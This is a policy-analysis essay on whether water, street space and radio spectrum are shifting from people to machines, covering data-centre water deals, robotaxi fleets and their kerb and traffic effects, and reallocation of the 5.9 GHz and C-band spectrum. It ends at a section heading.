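The current dispute is over the city's plan to acquire 150 acres of national forest so that it can raise a reservoir dam and more than triple its storage. Opponents say the water is for Google and that taking more from the Dog River would harm threatened salmon. The mayor says Google has nothing to do with it. *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026) gives the city's side some support, since the expansion plan dates from 1991 and a retired official says the large future customer in the city's water plan is not Google. But the city told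 federal officials in 2020 that its reservoir would be sufficient for at least ten years, then changed its assessment in 2021, the year Google announced its new buildings. The House of Representatives passed the land transfer in December 2025, and opponents were still fighting it in September 2026, according to *Action Needed to Stop the HR 655 Mt. Hood Land Grab* (Hough, 2026).

Residents don't seem to have lost water so far. Google's share implies that the rest of the city used about 2.9 billion litres in 2012 and 3.3 billion in 2024, a rise of 14 per cent, while the population grew by 12 per cent. Residents may well pay more, since the city forecasts that household water rates will rise by 99 per cent by 2036. Google's payments, including property taxes, should cover almost a quarter of the $260 million of work the city plans over 20 years. Whether residents are subsidising the company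 depends on how much of that work the city would have needed without Google, which is unclear.

### Tucson's Project Blue

Beale Infrastructure, a developer, planned a data-centre campus on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. Under the plan, the city would annex the land and supply drinking-quality water for two years, then treated wastewater through a new 18-mile pipeline. Beale Infrastructure (2025) told residents that it would spend over $100 million on the pipeline and replace every litre of water it consumed. It also said that this site and a second one would use 6 per cent of the city's reclaimed water. In August 2025, after large protests, the city council refused to annex the land or supply the water.

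Project Blue's developer went ahead under county rules with closed-loop air cooling. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the developer expects to use 57,000 to 76,000 litres of water a day, about as much as 110 to 145 homes use indoors. State permits for its wells allow more than four times that. State regulators voted four to one in December to approve its power agreement, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025), and work on the site had begun by April 2026. Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward* said the change in cooling had apparently led Amazon to withdraw as the customer.

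Tucson's council kept the city's water for other uses, but it didn't stop the project. The city also lost the pipeline, and the campus will probably need more electricity in summer, when the desert grid is under the most strain. That may still be a good exchange for a city that depends partly on the shrinking Colorado River.

### Uruguay

In 2023 Uruguay had its worst drought in more than 70 years. The reservoir that supplies Montevideo nearly emptied, and the state utility mixed in brackish water from the estuary, which made tap water salty. Google was then planning a data centre in neighbouring Canelones. After a lawsuit, the environment ministry released figures showing that the centre would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home.

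Google had not yet built anything, so the site didn't cause the shortage, but the timing made the plan very hard to defend. Google changed the design to air cooling, the government approved the smaller, revised project, and Google announced in August 2024 that it was starting construction. In February 2024, an environmental court in Chile partly reversed the permit for a Google site in Santiago, and the company said it would redesign that site to use air cooling too.

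Tucson and Uruguay obtained their changes before construction began, but The Dalles has to negotiate with a customer that already has buildings and a contract and uses a third of the city's water.

### Reclaimed water, drought clauses and disclosure

Treated wastewater is good enough for cooling, and using it saves drinking water. But many cities return it to a river or pump it into an aquifer, so evaporating it in a cooling tower leaves less for whoever relies on that water. Florida now requires large data centres to use reclaimed water where practical, but only if a line with enough capacity already reaches the edge of the property. Few sites are likely to meet that condition. *Data centers and water* (Rosenfeld, Burton and Borders, 2025) estimates that all alternative sources together supply under 5 per cent of the typical data centre's water.

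A company that promises to be "water positive" can still strain a town's water supply. It can replace its annual use by restoring a wetland or repairing canals, but the extra water may arrive in another season or another valley, and the town's treatment works still has to meet peak demand.

A drought clause in the supply contract can reduce a data centre's peak demand by capping its water use on the hottest days, or by requiring the operator to switch to dry cooling when the city reaches a set drought stage. A site needs both water-based and dry cooling equipment to comply, so the city has to require this before construction. If a contract guarantees a fixed volume without such a clause, other customers have to absorb the shortage.

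Several states have turned to disclosure. Utah's 2026 law requires new large data centres to report their expected water use before construction and their actual use every year, and the state must publish the figures for each site. The fine for not reporting is at most $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is too small to matter to a large operator. The annual figures also don't show how much water a site withdraws on the hottest day. Bills in California and New Jersey would require peak-day figures, which are much more useful to a utility deciding how much water it can promise. Han and colleagues also recommend reporting peak use, and they propose that developers pay for enough new capacity, or savings elsewhere, to leave a town with as much spare capacity as it had before.

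### Dry cooling and the electricity it needs

Dry cooling removes most of the conflict over local water but uses more electricity. Han and colleagues cite a large company's estimate that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana sites cuts electricity demand at the summer peak by 25 to 35 per cent compared with dry cooling. If that applies to the whole site, one that draws 100 megawatts with evaporative cooling would draw 133 to 154 megawatts with dry cooling, on hot afternoons when the grid is closest to a shortage.

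The extra electricity also uses water at power stations. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid*, a 2026 modelling study, emphasises that this water may come from a different river basin, where it could do more harm or less. Dry cooling saves water overall if

water saved on site > extra electricity × water per kilowatt-hour at the power station

For example, if dry cooling saves 1 litre of water for each kilowatt-hour of computing but needs an extra 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, it reduces total water consumption unless the power station consumes more than 5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Masanet's ranges for power stations other than hydroelectric ones stay below 5 litres, so dry cooling should usually reduce the total. It saves the most when the electricity comes from wind or solar panels, which consume almost no water.

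Newer servers may reduce the trade-off between saving water and saving power. Some AI servers can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C, which a dry cooler can supply without refrigeration until the outdoor air reaches about 40°C. Masanet expects such designs to save both water and power in many climates. Operators of older, air-cooled buildings would have to replace much of their equipment to benefit, and most can keep buying water at the ordinary rate.

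## Are roads, kerbs and pavements being turned over to automated vehicles?

Cities have so far reserved very little road space for automated vehicles. Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) mostly use the same lanes and kerbs as everyone else, and people have lost space to them mainly when the cars stopped in the wrong place. But a street can pass from one group of users to another without being rebuilt, as American streets did a century ago.

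### How cars took over the street

In 1910 most people in American cities thought of the street as open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others, including street traders and children at play. By 1930 most accepted that it was mainly for motor vehicles and that pedestrians should keep to the crossings. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) argues that this change of opinion came before the rebuilding of cities for cars and made it possible.

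His evidence comes mainly from newspapers, court cases and the car industry's own publications. At first, the law and much of the public favoured pedestrians. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles an hour. Most judges resisted rules that confined pedestrians to crossings, and juries nearly always sided with the pedestrian. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit officers with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

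In 1923, more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for a rule requiring every car to have a device that shut off its engine at 25 miles an hour. The petitions badly alarmed the car industry. Car interests paid for a large campaign against the rule, and voters rejected it by seven to one. Norton thinks the episode taught the industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for.

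One of its methods was ridicule. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was somebody who didn't know how to walk in a city. During local safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. Five large newspapers used "jaywalker" or a related word in 124 articles in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. A carmakers' association also sent newspapers blank accident forms, compiled the answers and sent back statistics and safety advice. The executive behind this service had decided before any forms came back that pedestrians were usually at fault.

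In January 1925, Los Angeles began requiring downtown pedestrians to use crossings and obey signals. A traffic commission dominated by car interests had hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to draft the ordinance. For the first months, police mostly blew whistles at offenders in front of amused crowds, and only later made many arrests. The ordinance worked, and other cities copied it.

Norton is more convincing on what the industry did than on how much difference it made. The historian Scott Bottles concluded that the public in Los Angeles chose cars over mass transit. The Cincinnati vote fits either view, since advertising alone is unlikely to explain a seven-to-one margin. Fear also kept pedestrians off the roadway. More than 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were on foot. Whatever the main cause, pedestrians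 lost part of the street through rules about who gives way and who is to blame, before engineers built the first urban motorways.

### How many robotaxis there are

| Operator | Vehicles | Date (2026) | Area served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,000 to 4,500 | October | 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September | Mainly large Chinese cities |
| WeRide | Over 1,800 | 31 July | More than 60 cities in 13 countries |

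The Waymo figures come from Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), and the others from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's report on Pony.ai's results, *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go, another large Chinese service, covered 30 cities by October. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides all of California's paid robotaxi rides, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Tesla has no permit there for an automated service, and Zoox's rides are free.

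Waymo's fleet is concentrated in a few places. A Bloomberg estimate reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put over 1,200 of the cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. The company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

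### Empty miles and congestion

A robotaxi drives without a passenger when it goes to collect one, moves to a busier area or returns to its depot. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up the mileage that Waymo reported from August 2023 to December 2025 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Waymo's cars carried a passenger for about 54 per cent of the 86 million miles. The share started at 36 per cent and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent in 2025. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a passenger, so robotaxis are only somewhat worse.

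In the latest data, for the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California were empty, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Total mileage rose by 18 per cent to 33.3 million, while the number of rides fell by 3 per cent to 4.08 million. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas, but the data aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

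On those figures, an average ride carries its passengers 4.25 miles and involves 8.2 miles of driving. The effect on traffic depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled.

| Alternative to the robotaxi | Miles of car traffic for that trip | Extra miles if a robotaxi replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Own car | 4.25 | 3.9 |
| Uber or Lyft, 40% of miles empty | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Bus, bicycle or walking | 0 | 8.2 |

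The table leaves out the miles that drivers of private cars cover while looking for parking, which robotaxis largely avoid.

Robotaxis account for roughly 0.04 per cent of all driving in California, so their effect on statewide congestion is negligible. The concern is congestion in a few dense districts. Erhardt and colleagues estimated in 2019 that weekday delays in San Francisco grew by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, and would have grown by only 22 per cent without Uber and Lyft. Those companies' cars added to delays partly by blocking a lane when they stopped to pick people up. About 5,700 of them were on the city's streets at peak times, nearly five times the robotaxi fleet in the whole San Francisco area today. Robotaxis therefore probably add little to the city's congestion now, but a fleet five times as large could add a good deal.

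Outsiders can't check street by street whether roads, kerbs and pavements are being turned over to automated vehicles. Companies may redact parts of their reports to the California Public Utilities Commission, and Waymo's public filings omit the number of trips in each neighbourhood.

A robotaxi needs no parking space while its passenger shops, but it needs kerb space to pick up and drop off passengers, and often somewhere to wait between trips. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars spent about 18 minutes between one passenger and the next. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, worth about $65,000, often for blocking traffic or stopping where it wasn't allowed.

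### When the cars stop

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation before proceeding. From about 5 p.m. the requests came faster than the workers could handle them, so some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

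In its answers to the regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops in which a car waited two minutes or more for help. In over 96 per cent of these, the car then drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve it in the rest, at most about 60 times. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. The 1,593 stops include some in ordinary traffic, so the figure overstates the number of blocked junctions. But Waymo may not know how many fire engines had to drive around its cars.

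That evening, the remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help. Human drivers also get confused in a blackout, but a fleet that shares software and a support centre can stop all at once. Waymo has since added earlier alerts and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask for help less often.

Those changes address only one cause. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 trapped dozens of Waymo cars near San Francisco's Presidio park, and that some ran out of charge and needed towing. In Austin in March, a Waymo car held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting. A copy of a Verge article, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, says such delays rarely appear in the crash data that companies must report to the federal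 government.

### Safety, and people who can't drive

Waymo reports an injury rate 82 per cent below that of human drivers in comparable conditions, over 220 million miles to March 2026, according to a forum post, *Autonomous driving safety*. The company chose the method, but other evidence is also favourable. A 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25 million miles, although it also relied on Waymo's mileage records. In California, Hubbard counted 201 collisions of any severity in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

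On this evidence, the benefit of avoided crashes probably far outweighs the harm from blocked streets. But the benefit and the harm fall on different people, and nobody has measured the harm from delayed ambulances well. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation that also described close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

People who can't drive have gained the most. When Waymo asked to expand in 2026, its 29 supporters included the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired and the National Federation of the Blind of California (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Blind passengers have long complained that human drivers turn away their guide dogs, which can't happen in a car without a driver. Wheelchair users who can't move to a car seat have gained less, because as of 2025 Waymo still sent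 them vans with human drivers. In California only adults can hold an account, so the service does little for teenagers.

San Diego's transit agency objected to the expansion, fearing that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks. The CPUC's staff ruled that this was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides where automated vehicles may drive, and approved the expansion in August.

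### Lanes, signals and pick-up zones

The clearest example of a reserved lane is in Japan, where automated trucks have had priority in one lane along about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway since March 2025. The priority applies on weekdays from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when there is room to spare for other drivers. China designated the inner lanes of a new expressway between Beijing and Xiong'an for automated driving, so nobody lost a lane they already had. In 2024 Michigan installed roadside sensors along three miles of a motorway lane near Detroit and kept the lane open to everyone.

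A connected traffic signal broadcasts its colour and the time until it changes, by radio or over the mobile network, so a car can adjust its speed to arrive on green. Human drivers can use the same information, and Audi has shown it on some dashboards since 2016. Robotaxis don't need it because they read signals with cameras. In the San Francisco blackout, a signal without power would have had nothing to broadcast.

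Signals could favour automated cars more directly. Researchers at North Carolina State University have proposed a white light that would signal human drivers to follow the car in front while automated cars coordinate traffic through the junction. In their 2023 simulation, this cut delays by 10.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the cars were automated. The researchers left pedestrians out of early versions and added them later. If a city gave automated cars longer phases, pedestrians would wait longer to cross.

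Airports usually decide where robotaxis may pick people up, as they do for Uber and ordinary taxis. City streets are harder to divide. San Francisco banned private cars from much of Market Street in 2020 to make room for buses and bicycles. In August 2025 the city let Waymo, and then the premium services of Uber and Lyft, pick up passengers there. Bus passengers and cyclists lost a little of their exclusive use of the street. The change favoured all three companies over private motorists, so only part of it was a shift from human to machine use.

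### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that bring meals and groceries, usually at walking pace. More than 20 American states allow them on pavements. Pennsylvania's 2020 law, among the most permissive, allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds unloaded to travel at up to 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas. San Francisco limited them in 2017 to three per company and nine citywide, and kept them out of busy areas. Toronto voted in 2021 to ban them from its pavements.

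Delivery robots can block wheelchair users where pavements are narrow. If a lamppost leaves a gap of 120 centimetres, a wheelchair nearly 70 centimetres wide can't pass a common delivery robot, which is about 57 centimetres across. A person on foot can turn sideways or step into the road, but a wheelchair user has to wait or go back. A blocked kerb ramp is worse because a wheelchair user may have no other way off the road. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described being stuck in a busy street because a robot was standing on the ramp. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robot trial.

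Because of cases like this, pavement robots come closer than robotaxis to taking space from people, though the number of people affected seems small and few cities count such incidents. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the British walking charity called for a complete ban in October 2026, as trials spread to London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that some American cities are instead considering charging robot companies, or using data from the robots, to make pavements more accessible. That could help wheelchair users if the money goes into wider pavements and ramps, but the robots would obstruct them before those improvements were made.

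### Which controls have worked

The power to withdraw a permit has had the clearest results. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company never returned to driverless service there. On 17 November 2026 the state barred Waymo from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" after Waymo's cars drove through construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Such a ban can also move robotaxis onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

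New York City has restricted new licences for Uber and similar cars since 2018. The cap slowed the growth of the fleet, but it also made existing licences valuable, and many drivers without one had to rent a licensed car. A cap on robotaxis in California would have a similar drawback, because Waymo would start with nearly all the licences.

Charging for empty miles is the most direct remedy for extra traffic, but it has hardly been tried. New York tried a limit instead. In 2019 it told ride-hailing companies to keep the time their cars spent without passengers in central Manhattan below about a third of the total, but a court struck the rule down before it could show results. San Francisco taxes robotaxi fares along with Uber's, generally at 3.25 per cent for a solo ride, or 65 cents on a $20 fare. The tax is the same however far the car drove to reach the passenger. A charge of 20 cents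 per empty mile would have raised about 78 cents from the average Waymo ride in the latest quarter, and the company would save money by cutting its empty driving. The company might also avoid outlying districts, where cars often return empty, or leave cars waiting at the kerb.

Charging for kerb time would discourage automated vehicles from waiting there. San Francisco tested a similar policy for human drivers between 2011 and 2013 by adjusting parking prices to demand. The city's evaluation found that drivers took 43 per cent less time to find a space.

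California and Texas both tightened their rules in 2026 after robotaxis obstructed emergency crews. Texas now requires emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In California, police can cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic offence, and companies must keep their cars out of areas that emergency services close off, according to Asperin's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026). These rules are too new to judge. Another California law lets local authorities fine companies up to $10,000 from 2028, but only when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), so a company whose car held up an ambulance for two minutes, as happened in Austin, would not be fined under that law.

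## Is radio spectrum moving from people to machines?

Radio spectrum shows little sign so far of moving from people to machines, and in the best-documented American case it moved from machines to people. Spectrum is the range of frequencies that phones, broadcasters, radars and sensors use to send signals through the air. Two transmitters on one frequency in the same area can interfere with each other, so governments decide who may use each band of frequencies. A band is fully available again as soon as a transmitter stops, and two towns far enough apart can use the same band at the same time.

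### How countries share out spectrum

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, maintains the treaty that allocates each band of the radio spectrum to one or more services, such as broadcasting, mobile phones, radar or amateur radio. Governments revise the treaty at a conference every three or four years, and will next do so in late 2027. Within those allocations, each country decides who may transmit.

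A regulator can license a band, giving the holder the right to transmit in it, usually in one area and for ten or fifteen years. Regulators often auction licences for mobile networks. In the usual American format, the price rises in rounds and bidders say how many blocks of frequencies they still want. The price stops rising when they want no more blocks in total than are on sale. An auction that began in December 2020 raised about $81 billion for 280 megahertz. The winners may carry almost any traffic they like.

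A regulator can also leave a band unlicensed, so that anyone may use it with a device that keeps to technical limits, mainly on power. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and many sensors work this way. Nobody pays for access, and when a band gets crowded everyone's connection slows down.

### Who has to give way

The treaty also ranks the services that share a band. A secondary service may not cause harmful interference to a primary one and must accept any interference from it. In the United States, unlicensed devices rank below both.

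Suppose a naval radar is the primary user of a band along one stretch of coast and operates 20 days a year. A radio club is a secondary user and runs a data link on the same frequency. The link works normally most of the year, but the radar may disrupt it on those 20 days, and the club has no right to protection. If the club's signal interferes with the radar, the club has to switch off, lower its power or change frequency, even if its link is years older. A nearby Wi-Fi router on that frequency has to give way to both.

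Like the rules for electricity shortages, this priority rule matters only when there is a conflict. Between licensees of equal rank, the newer one often has to protect the existing one from interference.

### The 5.9 gigahertz band

In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz, for radios in cars and beside roads. Each car would broadcast its position and speed about ten times a second, so that another car could warn its driver of a collision before either driver could see the danger. In 2014 the federal road-safety agency estimated that two such warnings, for junctions and left turns, could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and 1,083 deaths a year if every vehicle had the equipment.

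Hardly any vehicles ever had radios for exchanging warnings. A warning needs a radio in both cars, so if one car in ten has one, only about one encounter in a hundred can produce a warning. Early buyers would have paid for a feature that rarely worked. In 2017 the government proposed making the radios compulsory, but it never finished the rule.

In 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz of the 5.9 GHz band to unlicensed devices and kept the upper 30 for vehicles. A later order, *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), repeats the main reasons: the vehicle services had not materialised in 20 years, other bands and technologies could provide the same safety features or already did, and wider channels would make Wi-Fi faster. To protect the vehicle radios and government radars, the FCC limited the new unlicensed devices to indoor use.

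The US Department of Transportation opposed the split. The Intelligent Transportation Society of America (ITS America), an industry group, sued together with the association of state highway departments. The Amateur Radio Emergency Data Network, whose volunteers build backup data links for disasters, also sued. A federal appeals court rejected all their arguments in 2022, and in 2024 the FCC turned down a request from carmakers to restore the 45 megahertz.

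The strongest objection was that 30 megahertz would be enough only for basic warnings. The Institute of Transportation Engineers told the FCC that more advanced uses would probably be lost, including cars sharing sensor data and messages that protect pedestrians. Carmakers asked for another 40 megahertz. Consumer groups suspected that the industry wanted the extra spectrum for commercial services. The FCC replied that companies should first test the limits of what they had, and it required safety-of-life messages to have priority.

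The FCC estimated the benefits of the change at $17.2 billion and thought a $500 million cost estimate was probably too high. But it counted only the cost of moving vehicle systems out of the lower 45 megahertz. It excluded the cost of switching to newer radios because it considered that switch already under way. It also left out any lives that the advanced warnings would eventually have saved, which could be the largest loss. That loss is hard to estimate because carmakers had barely adopted the technology, and the FCC had some reason to stop reserving the band for it.

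Highway agencies also had to replace their equipment, because the FCC required a newer technology, cellular vehicle-to-everything, in the remaining 30 megahertz. Licences for the older radios can't run past 14 December 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Utah's transport department wanted the companies that profit from the unlicensed band to pay for the replacements. The FCC refused, citing a 1945 Supreme Court ruling that no licensee obtains "any vested interest in any frequency". It also saw no practical way to charge the owners of Wi-Fi equipment. In an auctioned band, by contrast, the winning bidders can pay the incumbents. After the auction that began in 2020, satellite operators could earn up to $9.7 billion for leaving early.

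This was a reallocation by the test used for the other systems, because vehicle radios lost 60 per cent of their band. But drivers lost almost nothing they were already using, and robotaxis don't depend on these radios. It also wasn't simply a move from machines to people, because the vehicle radios were meant to save lives and Wi-Fi serves cameras and thermostats as well as laptops. The FCC cites an estimate that the average American home with Internet access had 17 connected devices in 2023, up from 12 in 2020. In *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024), ITS America, which had sued over the split, welcomed the 2024 rules because highway agencies and companies could now install the new radios without special permission.

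### Which bands are changing hands now

The largest change now under way in the United States moves spectrum from satellites to mobile networks. The FCC will auction 160 megahertz, from 3.98 to 4.14 gigahertz, starting on 27 April 2027 (Telecompaper, *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*). Broadcasters use the band to send programmes to stations by satellite, and their association, the NAB, tried to limit the sale to 100 megahertz (Winslow 2026, *FCC Plans to Auction 160 MHZ of Mid-Band Spectrum*). The FCC has set dates by which satellite operators must move (Langan 2026, *FCC Sends 2027 Upper C-Band Auction Plan Into Motion*). Stations will have to manage with less satellite capacity or use other links, such as fibre.

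Amateur operators and weather forecasters have faced similar pressure. In 2020 the FCC withdrew amateurs' secondary rights between 3.3 and 3.5 gigahertz to make room for 5G. In 2019 it sold licences near 24 gigahertz despite warnings from the government's weather agency that 5G signals could spill into a neighbouring frequency that satellites use to measure water vapour. Mobile networks may get more bands for 5G and for 6G, which they expect to launch around 2030. The federal government is considering two, and a researcher's report favours the one at 4.4 gigahertz, according to Law360's *Open 4.4 GHz For Advanced Mobile Capacity, Report Says*. In Britain, Ofcom is trying to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in the upper part of the 6 gigahertz band (Blackman 2026, *Spectrum supercycle*).

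In all these cases the incumbents lose something to mobile networks, whose customers are mostly people with phones. Some of the new satellite spectrum is for people too. SatNews' *FCC Proposes 25 MHz Mid-Band Spectrum Auction* (2026) describes a plan to sell 25 megahertz for both 5G and direct-to-device links, which connect satellites to ordinary phones and would help people in places without a phone mast.

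Drones are the clearest example of new spectrum for machine use. In 2024 the FCC opened part of an aviation band around 5 gigahertz to drone control links, and it was due to vote on more spectrum in October 2026, according to *FCC to Vote on Restrictions for Device Testing* (Butts, 2026). The aviation band was lightly used, so the 2024 change took little from existing users.

Connected devices such as utility meters and industrial sensors already use the unlicensed band around 900 megahertz. The FCC is considering using part of the band for a ground-based backup to GPS. *How the FCC can protect IoT innovation in the 900 MHz band* (Beaujard, 2026) warns that this could disrupt existing devices. Beaujard works for Semtech, which makes chips for these devices, but the risk is real because unlicensed devices generally have no right to protection from interference. People may depend on both uses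 of the band, since the meters support their water and power supplies and a GPS backup would help ambulances find them.

### What machines send over mobile networks

Machines already outnumber phones on some mobile networks. At the end of June 2025, China had 1.81 billion mobile phone subscriptions and more than 2.8 billion connected devices on its mobile networks, according to the industry ministry, MIIT, in *上半年移动互联网累计流量同比增长16.4%* (2025). Devices made up about 60 per cent of the connections, but most of them send very little data. A meter that sends 100 kilobytes a day uses 3 megabytes a month. The average smartphone worldwide uses about 25 gigabytes a month, more than 8,000 times as much.

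The best public measurements of traffic from AI services come from Ericsson, which makes equipment for mobile networks. It examined a week of traffic on one operator's network in April 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026.

| | April 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI apps counted | 21 | 29 |
| Share of all mobile data | 0.06% | 0.31% |
| Share of AI traffic that users' devices sent | 26% | 30% |
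| ChatGPT's share of AI traffic | 60% | about 70% |

The earlier figures come from Ericsson's *GenAI’s impact on network data traffic today* (2025). Of the later figures, the overall share comes from Ericsson (2026), and the number of apps and the share from ChatGPT come from IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026).

The longer list of apps doesn't explain the growth, because ChatGPT was on both lists and its share rose about sixfold, from 0.036 to 0.22 per cent of all traffic. Ericsson warned against assuming the same growth on other networks. Its 2025 count left out AI features inside ordinary apps, so AI's true share was higher. Even so, video makes up almost 80 per cent of mobile data.

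AI apps matter more for the uplink, the traffic from devices to the network, which is only about 10 per cent of the total. If AI apps make up 0.31 per cent of all traffic and 30 per cent of their traffic is uplink, they account for about 0.9 per cent of uplink traffic. That share is still small, but uplink capacity is already tight for users far from a mast.

These figures measure people's use of AI more than use by machines. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question on a train is a human user of spectrum, even if the answer comes from a data centre. An AI agent that runs in a data centre and reads a thousand web pages sends most of that traffic through cables and uses hardly any mobile spectrum. The growth of bots on the web is therefore weak evidence of how spectrum use is changing.

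Other evidence also suggests that AI has had a small effect. AppLogic Networks' *2026 Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2026) put the growth of AI traffic on mobile networks at 80 per cent, but from a small base. Mobile traffic as a whole began to grow faster in many countries in late 2025, but *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*, by the analyst Wood (2026), concluded that AI was not the cause. Much of the traffic from household devices isn't on mobile networks. The ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) estimated that fixed networks carried 7.3 zettabytes in 2025, against 1.5 for mobile, and it counts traffic from devices on home Wi-Fi as fixed.

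Future growth could be larger. Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) models a city district in 2031 with 1,155 subscribers and 80 AI-assisted cameras, vehicles and similar devices per square kilometre. In its medium scenario, uplink traffic triples from 2025 and AI accounts for 8 per cent of the growth in all traffic. Most of the AI use comes from people with phones and smart glasses. Based on Ericsson's user numbers multiplied by minutes of use per day, the 80 devices account for about 16 per cent of the AI use, or a little over 1 per cent of the total growth.

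This scenario comes from a company that would sell the extra equipment. Ericsson's 2019 forecast of traffic per smartphone in 2025 was about 9 per cent too high, partly because new kinds of device didn't arrive as expected. In the model, however, each camera transmits for only 20 minutes a day. If the cameras ran all day, they would send 72 times as much data and account for most of the AI traffic.

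### Paying for a guaranteed share

Machines could take mobile capacity from people through changes inside a phone company's own network, without any government order. On the newest 5G networks, a company can reserve part of its capacity for a particular customer, which is called network slicing. IEEE Techblog reported that 46 companies now sell 106 services based on it, up from 65 services a year earlier. Ericsson suggests that automated systems could request and pay for guaranteed uplink capacity in real time, even when demand peaks.

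Suppose a mast near a stadium can receive 60 megabits a second, and the crowd wants to send 50 while a fleet of delivery robots wants to send 20. If the robots' owner has bought a guarantee, the crowd gets 40 and its videos take longer to upload. Without a guarantee, the crowd would probably get about 43. The difference is small here but could be large with a bigger fleet. A television crew or an ambulance service could also buy a guarantee, so sales of guaranteed capacity aren't evidence of a shift to machines unless companies disclose the buyers.

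### Why the rules don't ask whether a person is there

Spectrum rules classify services because interference depends on a signal's frequency, power, place and time, not on who benefits from it. Engineers can measure these properties without reading the signal's contents. A voice call and a meter reading may use the same phone network and frequencies, and encryption hides which is which. A rule that favoured human traffic would therefore be hard to enforce. It would also have to specify how to treat machines that serve people directly, such as a hearing aid, a heart monitor or a car calling for help after a crash.

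Some rules consider purpose. Safety-of-life messages have priority in the vehicle band, and distress frequencies are protected worldwide, whether a sailor or an automatic beacon sends the call. Amateur radio comes closest to a service reserved for people, since the treaty defines it as being for individuals with a personal interest in radio and no financial aim. It has secondary status in many of its bands, so amateurs had little legal defence when regulators wanted those frequencies for 5G and Wi-Fi.

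## Does the law let an operator put people before machines?

The law requires the operator of a grid, water system or telephone network to serve everyone on comparable terms, so the operator can seldom favor people over machines on its own initiative. It can do so when it shows a good reason or when a legislature orders it to. A website's owner has no such duty and can turn machines away at will.

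### Why operators have to serve everyone

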